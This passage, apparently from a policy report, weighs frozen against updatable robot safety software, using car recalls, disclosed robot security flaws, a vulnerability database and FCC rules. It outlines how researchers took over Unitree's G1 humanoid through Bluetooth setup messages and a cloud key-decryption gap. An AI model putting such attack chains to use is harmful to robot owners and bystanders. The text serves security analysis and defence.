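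A maker also cannot count on a known flaw staying secret. Google's and Anthropic's models separately found the same 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) dates the discoveries to May and early September. Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with the server's start-up protection on. Developers have corrected the source code, but Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines.

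Flaws are now found much faster than they are repaired, even in software that can be changed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 findings to software maintainers, some of them unconfirmed, and the maintainers had patched 629, about one in eight. An update route helps little if the maker has no staff to write and test repairs. If the code is frozen, the maker must do that work in the months before release, when correcting a mistake in read-only code means changing a design file instead of replacing chips.

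The maker of a frozen layer has only one chance to find and fix its flaws, while attackers can search for them again with each new model. A maker that relied on Sonnet 4.5 for its final review could have missed most of the flaws that Mythos 5.2 can find. It could repeat the review with the newer model, but it could not repair the frozen layer in robots it had already sold.

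## Car brakes broken and repaired by software

Volvo released brake software with a fault on 25 April 2025, and in June it began repairing the software in cars it had already sold. Both changes were possible because Volvo had not frozen the software. The recall, number 25V-392, covered 11,469 plug-in hybrid and electric cars in the United States.

Carmakers in the United States must legally report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency publishes the reports, so outsiders can follow a bad update and its repair almost day by day. In a recall, the maker tells owners about a defect and repairs it for free. If the defect is in software, the owner may only have to accept a download.

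### How the Volvo brakes failed

These cars slow down in two ways. In regenerative braking, the wheels turn the electric motor as a generator, which slows the car and charges the battery. In hydraulic braking, fluid under pressure pushes pads against discs at the wheels. A computer called the brake control module manages the hydraulic pressure.

"B" mode in the hybrids and One Pedal Drive in the electric cars rely heavily on regeneration. In either mode, the car slows firmly as soon as the driver lifts off the accelerator, so on a long descent the driver may not touch the brake pedal for minutes. The hydraulic brakes must still respond immediately when the driver needs them.

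With the faulty software, a driver who pressed the brake pedal after a long downhill coast could lose all braking. Volvo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) gave the condition as at least 1 minute 40 seconds of coasting downhill in one of these modes, without pressing the brake pedal and with little or no use of the accelerator. NHTSA asked for a fuller account, and twelve days after the first report Volvo filed an amended one, which shortened the time to 1 minute 30 seconds and added that the driver would get no warning.

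NHTSA released dashcam video of one such failure. Carscoops describes the footage as showing an XC90 hybrid descending a single-lane mountain road. About a minute and a half in, the brakes appear to fail. The car gathers speed, runs into an embankment and nearly overturns before the driver stops it. Volvo had received reports of three accidents, none with injuries.

Testing can easily miss a fault like this, because ordinary brake tests on a flat track don't include 90 seconds of downhill coasting. Automatic rollback would not have helped, because the brakes worked normally until that condition occurred.

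Volvo received the first customer report on 13 May, 18 days after releasing the software. It took another 29 days to reproduce the fault in its own tests. It reported the defect to NHTSA the next day, 12 June, and launched the recall on 16 June. According to Volvo's dealer bulletin *Recall R10329 BCM2 Software* (2025), workshops could install the corrected version, 3.6.4, immediately, and remote delivery would begin later that week.

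On 15 July, about 1,000 cars still lacked the repair, according to NHTSA. In a letter dated the same day, Volvo urged owners to accept the download or book a workshop visit, and to avoid both driving modes until then (*Safety Recall Notice*, 2025). Safety in those cars depended on whether the driver had seen the warning and remembered it. The number of unrepaired cars fell slowly after that. By the end of April 2026, Volvo had dealt with all but 82 of the 11,469 cars (*Recall Quarterly Report 25V392*, 2026).

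### How the faulty version reached the cars

Accounts differ on where the faulty version came from. NHTSA traces it to the over-the-air remedy for an earlier rear-view camera recall, 25V-282. CBT News' *Volvo recalls over 14K EVs, PHEVs over brake defects* describes the version as available only through dealers.

Volvo's documents confirm the connection between the brake and camera faults. The company's first report on the brakes traced the fault to software version 3.5.14. *Recall R10320 WAM Upgrade* (2025), a bulletin Volvo issued to dealers on 1 May, lists the same version as the fix for the camera fault, which affected 413,151 cars in the United States. Some cars must have received the software outside the camera recall, perhaps at the factory, because the brake recall includes cars of model year 2026 and the camera recall stopped at 2025.

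The documents are less clear about how the software was delivered. In the amended report, Volvo wrote that the recalled cars "have downloaded" the software, which could mean installation in a workshop or remotely. According to the bulletin of 1 May, dealers could get the software through VIDA, Volvo's workshop system, and owners should contact a retailer. Transport Canada described the camera repair as a wireless update, with a dealer visit as the alternative. Dealers could therefore install the faulty version from the start. NHTSA's statement that it also went out over the air is credible, but Volvo's recall reports do not confirm it.

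The uncertainty matters less to a robot maker than it may seem. If CBT News is right, technicians installed the update Volvo gave them, so a rule that only technicians may install updates would not have protected anybody. A physical key keeps out intruders but doesn't protect against a mistake in the official release.

Bundling the camera fix with other software was the bigger problem. Volvo listed the fix as a "Total Upgrade", so an owner who came in about a camera could leave with new brake software. CBT News reports that version 3.5.14 included a change to make the brake pedal feel "less stiff" after start-up, and that this change may have caused the defect. The recall covered only cars with the new brake software, so a camera update that left the brake module alone would have avoided the failures, as would freezing the brake module. A robot maker takes the same risk when it ships a better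 grasping policy and a revised safety layer in one file.

The list of affected cars also shows how repairs can make cars in the same fleet differ after sale. The recall covered hybrid and electric cars from model years 2025 and 2026, and older ones only if a workshop had replaced their brake module. Two 2022 cars that left the factory identical could therefore respond differently to the same update. A maker who tests each release only on machines in their original condition will miss such cases.

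### A wrong settings file in 50 Fords

In October 2024, Ford recalled 50 Mustang Mach-E electric cars from model year 2021 after a remote update to the anti-lock brake module (recall 24V-777). Ford's *Important Safety Recall Reminder* (2026), a letter to owners who had not yet had the repair, gives the cause as an incorrect calibration file. A calibration file holds the settings that fit general-purpose software to a particular vehicle.

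The module responded by switching to a default configuration without power assistance. The brakes still worked, but the driver had to push the pedal harder and further, and the car lost anti-lock braking, stability control and traction control. Several warning lamps came on at start-up.

The Ford module failed in a much better way than the Volvo's, because it had a reduced mode to fall back on and the driver knew about the problem before setting off. A robot's safety layer could likewise apply conservative built-in limits whenever its settings file does not match the machine. Those limits would be good candidates for freezing, because the maker needs them most when an update has gone wrong.

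In August 2025, Ford recalled eight of the same Mach-Es again, under recall number 25V-513. Ford's *Safety Recall 25S81* (2025) explains that the company's records listed these cars as repaired although they might not have the correct software. This time the mistake happened in the workshop, where a service tool failed to load the right version. Only 84.5% of the cars in the first recall had the correct software, according to Carscoops' *Ford's 97th Recall Is For A Recall Fix That Didn't Fix Anything* (2025).

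Ford had already found the same problem in earlier workshop repairs when it compared the software on each car with the version the recall required. In one recall, 98.2% of repairs had the correct software, according to Ford's *Chronology of Defect / Noncompliance Determination*. Ford had recorded the rest as fixed while the defect remained. For repair orders opened since 15 January 2025, Ford requires dealers to verify new recall software and obtain an approval code. Robot makers would need the same kind of check however they deliver updates, because a record that somebody ran an update does not show which version the robot is running.

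### A Jeep update that cut drive power

A remote software update cut drive power in Jeeps on the road. The recall, number 25V-710, covered Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids from model years 2023 to 2025, according to NHTSA's acknowledgment letter, *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025). The manufacturer, FCA US, told owners in *Important Safety Recall* that the update could disrupt communication between the telematics module, which connects the car to outside networks, and the processor that controls the hybrid drive.

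That processor may then reset without warning, which cuts propulsion if the car is moving, Carscoops reports. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles, and WardsAuto reports that the company believed all of them had the defect. Some owners reported losing power in the middle of a highway, according to Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update*. After they stopped and put the transmission in park, as the dashboard instructed, it would not go back into drive. Carscoops found no recorded accidents.

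Software for a network connection should not be able to stop a car. In a robot with the same dependency, a fault in the wireless module could reset the computer that keeps the robot balanced. Losing power is not a safe state for a humanoid or for a car in fast traffic.

According to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*, owners accepted the faulty update on a Friday by clicking a pop-up message. On Saturday evening, Jeep sent out an interim fix that restored the previous version and installed automatically, without owners' approval. The car only had to be switched on in a place with good mobile coverage, preferably for at least ten minutes. Jeep planned to start notifying owners on 25 November about a permanent remedy.

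Volvo asked for consent, and about 1,000 cars were still unrepaired a month later. Jeep did not ask, which removed one cause of delay. Installing without consent can spread a bad release faster, but Jeep limited that risk by sending software that had already run on the same cars. A robot maker could similarly allow installation without consent only when it returns robots to an earlier version that it still considers safe.

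### How many vehicles remote repairs reach

About a third of the vehicles recalled in the United States in 2024 could be fixed over the air, up from 21% in 2023, according to Auto Remarketing's *Recalls down in 2024, but unrepaired vehicles remain a major issue* (2025). Tesla accounted for 5.1 million of these vehicles.

The share of recalled vehicles that can be repaired remotely can mislead, because a few very large recalls dominate it. According to Envorso's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup*, 15 of 39 software recalls (38%) in the first quarter of 2026 allowed remote repair, but those 15 covered 82% of the affected vehicles. Most of the difference comes from one Ford recall of about 4.4 million vehicles for faulty trailer lights and brakes. Without it, the share of vehicles falls to about 52%. Many of the smaller recalls still required a visit to a dealer.

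These figures count vehicles that makers *could* repair remotely. The quarterly reports that makers file with NHTSA show how many got the repair. The table uses the reports on the Volvo brakes, Volvo's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V282* (2026) on the cameras, and Ford's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V488* (2026). The Ford recall covered pickups and SUVs that could lose electronic brake assistance, and owners could choose between a remote update and a dealer visit, as Automotive Dive reported.

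| Recall | Vehicles | Completed, third quarter of 2025 | Completed, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo brakes (25V-392) | 11,469 | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Volvo cameras (25V-282) | 413,151 | 88.5% | 92.4% |
| Ford brake assistance (25V-488) | 312,120 | 59.9% | 71.7% |

The data firm Recall Masters found that recall completion rates tend to stall between 75% and 87% in the long run, according to Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026). Both Volvo recalls had passed that range by the end of September 2025, within about five months of being announced. The Ford recall had not yet reached it at about the same age.

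The comparison favours remote repair, but it is weak evidence. The long-run range covers recalls of every kind, including some with remote remedies. Makers also report a single total for remote and workshop repairs, so these reports don't show how many of the repaired Volvos went to a workshop. The Volvo brake recall also had the advantage of a frightening video and an urgent public warning from the regulator. Even so, Volvo had dealt with roughly nine in ten of the cars within five weeks of reporting the defect, which would be hard to match if every owner needed an appointment.

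The Ford recall is also a good argument against freezing brake software. By the end of 2025, Ford had repaired 223,875 vehicles without having to replace a part in each one.

### Repairs that makers had to repeat

A recall's completion rate counts the vehicles that received the remedy, whether or not the remedy works. By the end of 2025, Volvo had counted 381,641 cars as remedied in the camera recall, but all of them now need a different repair. Volvo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2026) describes a new recall that replaces the old one and covers the same 413,151 vehicles.

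Volvo first blamed a fault code that could disable the camera for the rest of a drive. After customers kept complaining, it opened another investigation in July 2025, and by February 2026 it blamed image rendering, the set-up of the camera link and the software's general performance. If any of the 11,469 cars in the brake recall got the faulty software version from the first camera update, that update put their brakes at risk without reliably fixing the camera.

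Repeated repairs are common. Envorso's *Software Recall Statistics* (2026) counts 232 software recalls in 2025, affecting nearly 18 million vehicles, and gives a rework rate of 13.4%, where rework means needing more than one attempt to fix a software defect. It counts 343 reworked recalls over the previous four years, an average of 86 a year, whereas 13.4% of 232 is only about 31. Part of the gap may be because makers have had less time to discover failed repairs from 2025, in which case that year's rate will rise.

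The 13.4% is a rough figure. Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025's recalled vehicles, report finds* says Recall Masters counted only 119 software campaigns in 2025, affecting almost 8.2 million vehicles. The two firms evidently define a software recall differently. The rework figure also combines remote and workshop repairs, and Ford's experience shows that both can fail.

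NHTSA uses a model to find risk factors in recall campaigns. For that model, the agency classed any recall with an over-the-air remedy as high risk, along with recalls of air bags and recalls of more than 150,000 light vehicles (*Recall Completion Rates Report Update*, 2025).

The rework rate of roughly one in eight combines repairs that fail to fix a fault with repairs that introduce a new one. Most failed repairs are of the first kind, and they leave the product no worse than one that has the same fault and can't be updated. The Volvo update was worse because it broke something that had worked. A maker deciding whether to allow updates to a safety layer needs a separate figure for how often updates introduce new faults.

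### One fault in every machine, and release in stages

A software fault can affect every machine that has the faulty version. Ford estimated that 1% of the vehicles in its brake-assistance recall had the defect, or about 3,100 out of 312,000, according to Automotive Dive. Volvo's estimate for its brake recall was 100%, so although that recall was far smaller, it involved more than three times as many defective vehicles.

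The same property makes software repairs powerful. Once Volvo had a working version 3.6.4, it could send identical copies to every affected car without first checking each one for the fault.

Makers can reduce the danger by releasing an update in stages, as Volvo did with the second camera repair. According to Volvo's dealer announcement *Recall R10333* (2025, revised February 2026), workshops received the software on 16 February. Remote delivery followed on 9 March for cars from model year 2025, in the two weeks after 16 March for 2023 and 2024 cars, and from 30 March for the oldest cars.

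Staged rollouts would have been very effective against the Ford and Jeep faults because both showed up quickly. The Ford's warning lamps came on at start-up, and Jeep owners were complaining the same weekend. If Jeep had sent its update to a few hundred cars first and waited several days, most of the 24,238 cars might never have received it.

It works less well when a fault appears only in rare conditions. Suppose a fault appears in any one machine with probability *p* during the waiting period. The chance that it appears in at least one machine in a first group of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in 4,000, a first group of 200 machines has only about a 5% chance of exposing the fault. A group of 4,000 has a 63% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 12,000 machines.

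The rate of one in 4,000 is an assumption, but it is plausible for the Volvo fault. The company knew of three accidents, and the recall covered 13,455 cars in the United States and Canada. A first group of that size would have included every recalled car. Most robot fleets are smaller, so their makers cannot rely on customers to reveal a rare fault and must look for it themselves before release.

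If the first group had been a few hundred Volvos in a flat region, they might never have coasted downhill long enough to lose their brakes. Staging by model year delays the discovery of faults that affect only older cars with replacement parts. A robot maker would do better to include different sites, tasks and repair histories in the first group.

Staging also delays good repairs. Volvo's schedule for the cameras left the oldest cars waiting six weeks after workshops had the software, which was tolerable for a camera that sometimes failed to show an image. With brakes that might not work, the same delay would have left drivers in known danger to guard against possible faults in the update. Volvo told drivers to avoid two driving modes in the meantime. A robot maker could enforce such a restriction, for example by lowering the maximum speed of every arm until it has the repair, provided that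 nobody can use the same command to raise the limit.

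## Connected robots whose flaws were found after sale

American carmakers have to report how many vehicles they have repaired. Outsiders learn about robots' flaws and repairs mostly from independent security researchers, who usually tell the maker about a flaw first and publish it once a repair is ready or a deadline has passed. Their accounts show how quickly makers respond, but rarely how many owners get the repair.

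On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, a research and teaching version of the G1 humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. The G1 costs about $20,000 and weighs about 40 kilograms. Long and colleagues used a simulated G1 to test their stop controller.

### Taking over a humanoid from Bluetooth range

The G1 uses Bluetooth during set-up, when the owner's phone tells the robot which Wi-Fi network to join. The robot accepted the first set-up messages from any nearby device, without pairing. A secret key protected the important commands. The robot gave out that key only in encrypted form, but Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the service did this for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot.

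With the key, an attacker could reach the code that handles Wi-Fi settings. Mistakes in that code gave the attacker full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The second route did not need Bluetooth, because an attacker on the robot's network could misuse a file upload in its chatbot service to run code on the same computer. A flaw in the robot's chatbot therefore gave access to the computer that controls its legs, much as a fault in the Jeep's telematics module could cut its drive power.

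Laflamme, quoted by Paganini, says an intruder could then spy through the robot's cameras and microphones or walk it out of the building. The intruder could also replace the onboard AI models, tamper with the perception and movement software, and disable "collision detection and other safety checks".

A compromised G1 could use the same attack on other G1s within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tested this with only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread through a warehouse. The attack also takes skill, and VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates its complexity as high and its severity as 7.7 out of 10.

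The published accounts do not mention any safety limit outside the compromised computer. The G1's motor drives may have limits, but Laflamme's list implies that at least some of the safety checks ran in software an intruder could change. If a separate circuit that could not be changed had capped each joint's speed, the intruder would have controlled a slower robot, but could still have used it to spy on people, and the robot could still have fallen on someone.

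### Repairs on the server and in the robot

Unitree repaired its cloud service first. Laflamme had found in May 2026 that the service lacked an ownership check, and Unitree added one between 1 July and 6 August. This protected every G1 at once, including those whose owners never install updates, from the attack as he had demonstrated it.

The server repair left the faulty code in the robots. According to The Hacker News, anyone who had an account bound to the target robot, or already had its key, could still use the cloud-assisted route. The repair would therefore not have stopped an attacker who had collected keys before July.

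Fixing the faults in the robot itself required new firmware. The day after Laflamme published, The Hacker News could not confirm that any fixed version existed. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, but Modern Robotics notes that Laflamme has not checked this himself. The server repair took about two months from discovery, and the firmware fix took three to four months.

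Laflamme praised Unitree's security team for its quick response, and the company paid him a reward. But this was the second attack in a year to start from the same Bluetooth set-up. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published one that worked on two of Unitree's robot dogs and two of its humanoids, including the G1, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Fixing individual flaws gives limited protection while strangers can still send messages to the set-up code. A button on the robot that physically switches on Bluetooth set-up for a few minutes would keep out attackers who cannot touch the robot. Unlike the Tricon's key, the button would switch off automatically.

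Some flaws remain because customers want the access that an attacker would misuse. Laflamme and a colleague had earlier found two flaws in the Go2, one of Unitree's robot dogs. Laflamme (2026) reports in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* that Unitree released a remote update for one of them in February 2026. The other will probably stay in the EDU versions because of "the nature and requirements of that offering". People buy these robots to run their own programs, and a laboratory that trains its own learned policy needs direct access to the motors, so the maker can't just lock the main computer. A separate safety layer could limit what the motors do while leaving that computer open.

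### Shark vacuums repaired without new firmware

SharkNinja fixed a security flaw in its robot vacuums entirely on the server. Each vacuum held a digital certificate that identified it to an Amazon cloud service, but SharkNinja had not limited the certificate's access to that one vacuum. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 extracted the certificate from one vacuum and used it to send commands to another. He could watch the second vacuum's camera feed and read its stored home map and Wi-Fi password.

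He tested the attack only on vacuums he had bought. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that he also counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one of Amazon's regions over 24 hours, and that 673,816 of those devices answered a harmless probe.

SharkNinja took 141 days to repair the flaw, although the repair only required narrowing the permissions in its own Amazon account. Tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March, and the company acknowledged it on 12 March. In July it promised a repair by the 10th but missed that date, and he then published the technique while the flaw was still open. SharkNinja repaired it on 20 July, according to Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, and told Tom's Hardware the next day that it had "completely addressed" the problem.

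A similar flaw exposed about 6,700 of DJI's Romo vacuums in February 2026, and DJI repaired it within weeks. SharkNinja's long delay therefore had little to do with the technology.

Unlike firmware updates, server repairs reach every machine immediately, even if its owner has forgotten that it can be updated. But they only change who can send commands. Each SharkNinja vacuum had a program that passed short commands from the cloud straight to the operating system, and a repair made only on the server leaves that program in place. Anyone who broke into the company's own cloud account could presumably still use it. A vacuum can do only limited physical damage, but the safety of a robot arm with the same design would depend completely on the security of its maker's cloud account.

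### A robot dog with no reported repair

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics. Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, has published two sets of flaws in the robot. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (INCIBE, 2025) reports that its control protocol had no encryption or authentication. An attacker could record genuine traffic, imitate the operator's tablet and take full control of the robot over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. The robot's network sockets also accepted any device plugged into them.

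Nine months later, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) listed three more flaws, in version 5.5.0 of the controller app. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, steer the robot and operate its emergency stop. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

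If the operator's stop command travels over the same connection as the steering commands, an attacker who takes over that connection can also block the stop command. The wired stop circuit on Universal Robots' arms does not have this weakness. INCIBE does not say whether the Vision 60 has a separate stop button on its body.

Both advisories state that no solution had been reported. The July advisory still had the same wording when Modern Robotics covered the flaws on 4 December. Ghost Robotics may have made repairs without announcing them, since military suppliers often say little in public. Without an announcement, though, an owner cannot tell whether to keep the robot off shared networks. INCIBE lists no known exploitation of any of the six flaws.

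### Safety settings on collaborative arms

In 2017, the security firm IOActive assessed more than a dozen robots from makers including Universal Robots, SoftBank and Rethink Robotics. It found nearly 50 security flaws and demonstrated attacks on collaborative arms, which are built to work beside people without a fence. An intruder could change an arm's safety settings over a network.

On a collaborative arm, limits on speed and force protect people in place of a fence. A checksum like the one on Universal Robots' arms can reveal a change to those limits, but only if somebody compares it with the value recorded at installation.

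The makers responded poorly. In IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), one of the researchers recalls that four of the six makers replied, two promised repairs that never came, and one flaw was patched more than a year later. The article does not show how Universal Robots or any other individual maker responded.

It also describes a new study of three consumer robots by IOActive and the Spanish company Alias Robotics. An AI agent did most of the analysis, starting with only the product's name and access to the robot. People guided it and stepped in when tests reached the makers' cloud systems. The team found 38 flaws, 16 of them critical. Login details from one robotic lawnmower worked across the whole fleet and gave access to 267 others. A powered exoskeleton worn on the legs accepted motor commands over Bluetooth from up to 70 metres away without authentication.

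IOActive sells security assessments, so it benefits when robots look insecure. Its study is still evidence against the hope that AI tools will struggle with unusual devices as much as they might with other obscure code. Most of the flaws were basic omissions, such as a missing password, which are much easier to find than the subtle mistakes that AI models have found in roots of trust.

### A database of robot flaws

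On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. The security firm VicOne helped build it. Modern Robotics reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

| Group of records | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,134 assessed records | 897 allow an attack over a network or from nearby | 79.1% |
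| 255 robot-specific records | 167 allow an attack over a network with no login and no action by the user | 65.5% |
| 255 robot-specific records | 127 have confirmed evidence of a fix | 49.8% |
| 255 robot-specific records | 81 could have serious physical safety effects, in the group's judgement | 31.8% |

In the Siemens controllers and the older iPhones, the need for physical access compensated for flaws that nobody could repair. Connected robots mostly lack that protection, since only eight of the assessed records describe flaws that an attacker must touch the hardware to exploit.

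The database contains only disclosed flaws, so it leaves out those that nobody has found and those that makers repaired quietly. It also over-represents robots that researchers can afford or find interesting. A single study can shift the totals. If each of the 38 flaws IOActive reported in three consumer robots had its own record, those robots would account for about 15% of the robot-specific records.

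For the same reason, the percentages don't measure how often robots are attacked. The 79.1% describes only where an attacker would have to be. Each record also counts once, whether the flaw affects 50 robots or half a million. Modern Robotics found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw, which exposed hundreds of thousands of machines.

The true share of repaired robot flaws is probably above 49.8%, because that figure counts only flaws with "confirmed evidence of a fix", and others may also have been repaired. New firmware exists for the G1, for example, but the flaw's discoverer has not verified it. Recent flaws have also had little time to receive a fix. The comparison with AI software, where 90% of records have a confirmed fix, is more informative because the same group compiled both figures. Part of the gap may still come from better record-keeping for AI software,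 since developers of widely used software tend to publish a note with every repair.

### How long robots stay unrepaired

The individual cases give a rough idea of the delay between a report and a repair.

| Robot | Flaw found or reported | Repair | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, one of two flaws | 3 November 2025 | Remote update, 24 February 2026 | 113 days | Laflamme |
| Shark vacuums | 1 March 2026 | Server, 20 July 2026 | 141 days | Tom's Hardware, Rogerson |
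| Unitree G1, ownership check | May 2026 | Server, July to 6 August 2026 | About two months | Paganini |
| Unitree G1, code in the robot | May 2026 | Firmware, 1 September 2026 | Three to four months | Modern Robotics |
| Vision 60, second set of flaws | By 27 July 2026 | None reported by 4 December 2026 | Over four months so far | INCIBE, Modern Robotics |

Five cases are too few to estimate an average delay, and researchers chose these robots because they expected to find flaws. The cases do show that the type of repair did not determine the delay. SharkNinja took longer to change permissions on a server than Unitree took to write, test and distribute new software for the Go2.

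All the delays are measured up to the maker's release of the repair. Owners who have to install it themselves may do so much later or never. The accounts don't include the number of Go2 or G1 owners who have the new firmware. The nearest comparisons are Ford's brake-assistance recall and the Tricon. More than a quarter of the Ford vehicles were still unrepaired at the end of 2025, and older versions of the Tricon were still in use almost four years after the fix. Ford wrote to its customers about a legal safety recall, whereas a robot owner may get only a notice in an app.

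### Whether neglect weakens the case for updates

Some makers of connected robots never write fixes for flaws found after sale, and some owners never install the fixes that exist. This casts doubt on the main argument for a changeable safety layer, which is that the maker can repair it.

If makers issue fixes for a fraction *f* of known flaws, and each fix reaches a fraction *a* of robots, the chance that a given flaw is repaired on a given robot is *fa*. With *f* = 0.5, close to the database's figure, and *a* = 0.72, the share that Ford had reached by the end of 2025, that chance is 0.36. An owner who bought the robot because its maker could repair it would get the repair only about one time in three. This estimate is pessimistic, since the true value of *f* is probably higher.

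Supporters of updates can reply that the maker should install them automatically. Owners then don't have to act, and *a* rises close to 1, at least for robots that are switched on and connected. The Shark repair is an extreme example because it reached the whole fleet without anyone installing anything. In the calculation, automatic installation raises the share of flaws repaired from 0.36 to 0.5.

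Automatic installation cannot raise the share any further, because it cannot install repairs that don't exist. If *f* were 0.9, as for the AI software in the database, automatic installation would raise the share from 0.65 to 0.9. The reply therefore works well except for customers of negligent makers, whom it helps little. When IOActive and Alias Robotics contacted the exoskeleton's maker, Hypershell, about the flaws, the company answered that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports.

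Automatic updates also make the update system more attractive to attackers, and several robot makers have built theirs badly. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that Unitree encrypted its firmware updates with a key that outsiders could recover. Someone could alter an update and the robot would still accept it. As with the Siemens controllers, the encryption hid the software but did not prove who wrote it. In February 2026 the flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products, although nobody had publicly described a way to install altered firmware without the owner's knowledge.

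Ecovacs, another maker of robot vacuums, had a similar problem. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* describes how attackers could send malicious updates to several models because the vacuums did not check the integrity of downloaded code. Later software versions are not listed as affected, so the vacuums needed an update to fix the flaw. The window-cleaning robot in IOActive's study also accepted any firmware, signed or not.

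These examples suggest a way to decide which parts of a robot should accept updates. If a part has *n* serious flaws, an update route removes about *nfa* of them and adds *u* of its own. With *fa* at 0.36, a main computer that runs Bluetooth, cameras and a chatbot and has 20 flaws would lose about seven. Even if the route adds one flaw, the robot is much safer. A small safety layer with two flaws would lose 0.7 on average and gain one, leaving its owner slightly worse off. The flaw counts are invented, and a maker that signs its updates properly and repairs nearly everything could reverse the second result. This method also treats all flaws as equally dangerous, but a flaw in the update route can give an attacker control of every robot in the fleet, while a programming mistake in the safety layer may only matter in one rare situation.

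## Laws that limit and require changes to robot software

In July 2026, an American rule would have barred makers from sending even security patches to many foreign-made robots, but regulators suspended it the same day. European laws that take effect in 2027 will instead require makers to supply security fixes for years, and will also restrict changes to a robot's safety limits.

### The American listing of foreign-made robots

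On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and new models of listed equipment cannot get this authorisation. In a fact sheet, the FCC (2026) said that models it had already authorised could stay on sale and that owners could keep using them.

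A group of executive-branch agencies, not the FCC, decided that the robots posed an unacceptable risk, and the law then required the FCC to list them. The agencies warned that hostile actors could use the robots to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer" them. According to *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the agencies' evidence included a flaw that let an attacker take over certain humanoids and spread the attack to others nearby. This was probably the Unitree attack published in 2025.

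The listing covers robots that move on the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) with their docking station, and have sensors, a network connection and software for functions such as navigation. Its definition of software explicitly includes the weights of machine-learning models. The listing excludes fixed industrial arms, such as a warehouse arm bolted to the floor, but may cover a humanoid working beside one.

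"Foreign-made" refers to where a robot is produced, so American companies that build their robots abroad are also covered. A robot generally counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65% of its total component cost.

### A ban on repairs and the waiver that suspended it

The listing threatened existing robots because of a rule the FCC had adopted nine months earlier. Makers can normally alter authorised equipment through what the FCC calls permissive changes. A Class I change does not degrade the characteristics the FCC accepted and generally requires no filing. For a Class II change, the maker must submit test results and wait for the FCC's acknowledgement before marketing the modified equipment.

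In October 2025, the FCC excluded everything on the Covered List from both procedures, effective that December. This included devices it had authorised before listing them. Listing foreign-made robots would therefore have left no legal way to change the software in robots that Americans already owned.

The FCC's engineering office suspended this effect on the day of the listing. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. These include security patches and updates that keep a robot working with new operating systems. As in its earlier waivers for drones and routers, the office cited concern about the continued safe operation of existing models.

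| Foreign-made devices | Added to the list | First waiver | Original end date, at the earliest | Current end date, at the earliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 22 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Home routers | 23 March 2026 | 23 March 2026 | 1 March 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Mobile robots | 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |

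The drone waiver came 30 days after the listing, and the later two came on the same day. The first waivers covered only Class I changes. In May, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) added Class II changes and moved both end dates to 2029. The office also said it would recommend that the full commission consider writing the waiver into its rules, including for similar equipment listed in the future. Squire Patton Boggs notes that this rulemaking has not begun.

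Unitree released its firmware repair for the G1 humanoid five weeks after the listing. Without the waiver, the rule would have blocked that repair for any G1 the FCC had authorised for American customers.

However, the waiver does not remove the original worry that a foreign maker might seize control of its robots, because it keeps open the update channel, an obvious way to do so. Without the waiver, known flaws would have remained in every existing robot, making it easier for everyone else to seize control.

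A legal ban on updates is also worse than a technical freeze, which prevents repairs but protects the software against attackers. Under a ban, the robot would still install any file with a valid signature. An attacker who stole the maker's key could therefore change the software, but a maker that obeyed the law could not repair it.

It is unclear how far the waiver covers new learned policies. An update that stops a robot from dropping boxes on people plainly mitigates harm, but one that teaches it to fold laundry may not qualify, because the FCC mentions "continued functionality" and does not mention new functions.

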